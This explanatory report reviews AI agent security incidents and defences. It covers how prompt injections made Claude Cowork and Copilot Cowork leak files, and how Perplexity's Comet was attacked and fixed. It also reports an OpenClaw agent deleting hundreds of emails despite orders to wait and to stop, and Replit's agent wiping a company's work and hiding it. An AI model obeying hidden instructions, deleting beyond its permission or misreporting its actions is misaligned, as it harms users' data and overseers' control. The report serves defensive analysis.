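| 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity issues a first fix |
| 27 January 2026 | Zenity Labs gets around it with another form of the same file address |
| 11 February 2026 | Perplexity issues a second fix |
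| 13 February 2026 | Zenity Labs confirms that the attack no longer works |

The final fix is a rule in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. The user can still open them. Such a rule can easily leave a gap, as the failed first fix showed. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. Zenity Labs calls this a soft boundary because it still depends on the model.

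Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said of the weakness, "This is not a bug," and he is right that hostile text can still mislead the model. The file theft, though, was possible because an agent reading a stranger's invitation could also open local files, and Perplexity removed that access. The same fix wouldn't protect data in websites where the user is signed in.

The status of the password attack is less clear. Zenity says that Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before the announcement, and that 1Password confirmed the cause was in Perplexity's browser. 1Password had an interest in that conclusion, though the description of the attack supports it. The timeline in Zenity Labs' report covers only the file theft.

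### File theft through Claude Cowork

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, researchers at PromptArmor published a way to steal files through it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file she found online. The file looks like a skill for analysing property, but it contains an instruction hidden in tiny white text. When she asks Cowork to analyse her documents, it uploads one of them to the attacker's account without ever asking her to approve anything. The stolen document contains financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

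Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine that blocked almost all outside addresses, and the block worked as configured. But the permitted addresses included Anthropic's own service, where customers can store files. The hidden instruction included the key to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the file went to the attacker's storage at a permitted address. A list of permitted addresses can't distinguish between two customers of the same service, so the system would also have to check whose account the request used.

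PromptArmor tested the attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate scenario where the victim was a developer, PromptArmor also made Claude Opus 4.5 leak customer records by the same route. Opus 4.5 was harder to mislead in tests, but this one success shows that switching to the stronger model didn't eliminate the vulnerability. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts either attack took.

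Johann Rehberger, who later broke through Claude Code's auto mode, had reported the Cowork weakness to Anthropic when it affected only the Claude chatbot. PromptArmor says that the company acknowledged the report without fixing the problem, and The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* also notes that the flaw was known before Cowork existed. The flaw puts more files at risk in Cowork, because a chatbot usually has only the files a user uploads to it, while Cowork can have access to a whole folder.

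Anthropic had warned users not to connect folders containing sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objects, as Simon Willison had, that non-programmers can't be expected to recognise a prompt injection. The objection seems fair, especially since the victim here would have seen nothing unusual in the document. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files, but this doesn't establish that the planned changes stopped the attack.

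### A leak through the user's own inbox

An action that looks too harmless to need approval can leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its user without asking first. The email could include an image hosted on an outside website. When the user opened the email, her mail program requested the image, and the image's web address could carry data to whoever ran the website.

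The stolen data could include links to files in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Anyone who received such a link could download the file without a password. Willison describes a possible attack, not a theft from a customer.

The exemption for messages to oneself failed because displaying a message can also send something out, which neither the agent's action nor an approval prompt for it would make obvious. The designer presumably reasoned that such messages couldn't reach anyone else, which would be true of plain text. Blocking outside images in messages the agent writes would be a simpler defence than asking the user to approve every note to herself.

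### Mail deleted by mistake

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act without her permission, but it began deleting messages anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. She stopped it there by ending all its processes.

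According to Yue, her inbox was too large for the context window, and the harness lost her instruction to wait when it condensed the history, a step called compaction. Codex also does this, so the problem isn't specific to OpenClaw. Her account is plausible but unproven. She had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one and hadn't yet worked that part out.

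She had also tried the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. If her explanation is right, those trials showed almost nothing about how the agent would handle her real mail, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A copy of the full inbox would have been a better test.

The evidence is her posts and screenshots. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, the screenshots show the agent ignoring her messages to stop. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails. Mail services often keep deleted messages for a while, so she may have been able to recover some.

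Her order to wait was a sentence in the prompt, and her order to stop was another message. These two safeguards were only text, so either could fail if the model didn't see it or didn't obey it. Ending the process worked because it didn't depend on the model. A mail connector without permission to delete would have protected her from the start, with the minor inconvenience of having to delete the messages herself.

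After the deletions, the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a permanent rule to get approval first. A rule in a persistent file is somewhat better than one in the conversation, because the harness can reload it after compaction, but it is still only an instruction, which the agent may not follow.

Replit's coding agent also wiped out a company's work during a 12-day experiment in 2025 and then tried to hide what it had done, according to Windows Central. That brief account doesn't include which permissions made the loss possible. Press coverage probably gives too little weight to the harmful overwrites described earlier, because deletions make more memorable stories.

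### One company's models or several

None of these failures depended on models from several companies. The OpenClaw bug would have existed with any model, and so would the skills that led people to install malware. In the Cowork demonstrations, all the models came from Anthropic. A single model is also enough for the Comet attack, which required an agent that could read an invitation and open local files, and for the Copilot Cowork leak, which required one that could read hostile text and write an email.

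Yue's accident is the one a multi-model product might make more likely. In such a product, an instruction to wait for permission would have to be preserved during compaction and in every brief the orchestrator writes. If each handover kept the instruction 98% of the time (an invented figure), the chance of it remaining after ten handovers in sequence would be about 82%. The added risk would come from dividing the work, so it would exist even if all the models came from one supplier.

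All these cases also predate Perplexity's Hybrid Compute, its local-first mode and Teammates, so they can't show whether a cloud model from one company and a local model from another fail in new ways when they share a user's files.

### Which protection would have stopped each failure

The table compares five protections. "Sandbox" includes limits on the files, accounts and network addresses an agent can use, and "approval prompt" means a prompt that the software enforces before the agent acts. Most entries are judgements based on the published descriptions, since nobody reran the attacks with each protection in place.

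| Case | Patch | Vetted add-on list | Sandbox | Approval prompt | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw takeover | Yes | No | Unreliable, because the attacker could change its settings | Yes, before connecting to a new address | Only for damaged files |
| ClawHub skills that asked users to install malware | No | Yes, if the review caught them | No, because the user ran the malware | Unlikely | No |
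| ClawHub skills with malicious code inside | No | Yes, if the review caught them | Probably, with strict network rules | Unlikely | No |
| Comet, local files | Yes, the second one | No | Yes, if it excluded local files | Yes, before the file left | No |
| Comet, password manager | Yes, according to Zenity | No | Yes, if it excluded the password manager | Probably | No |
| Claude Cowork | Planned by Anthropic | No, because an ordinary document would also work | Only if it checked the destination account | Perhaps | No |
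| Copilot Cowork | Yes, by blocking outside images | No | Yes, by the same method | Unlikely | No |
| Yue's inbox | No single bug to fix | No | Yes, if the agent couldn't delete mail | Yes | Yes |

A backup would have helped most with Yue's inbox, because it can restore lost data but can't take back a copy that a thief has. Protecting against theft requires blocking the data before it leaves, and changing passwords if that fails.

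The entries for approval prompts are the least certain, because a prompt only helps if the user recognises the danger. The Cowork upload would have been harder to spot than the command that most of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse. The prompt would have shown a request to Anthropic's own service, which looks like an ordinary part of using Claude, and the only sign of trouble would have been somebody else's key.
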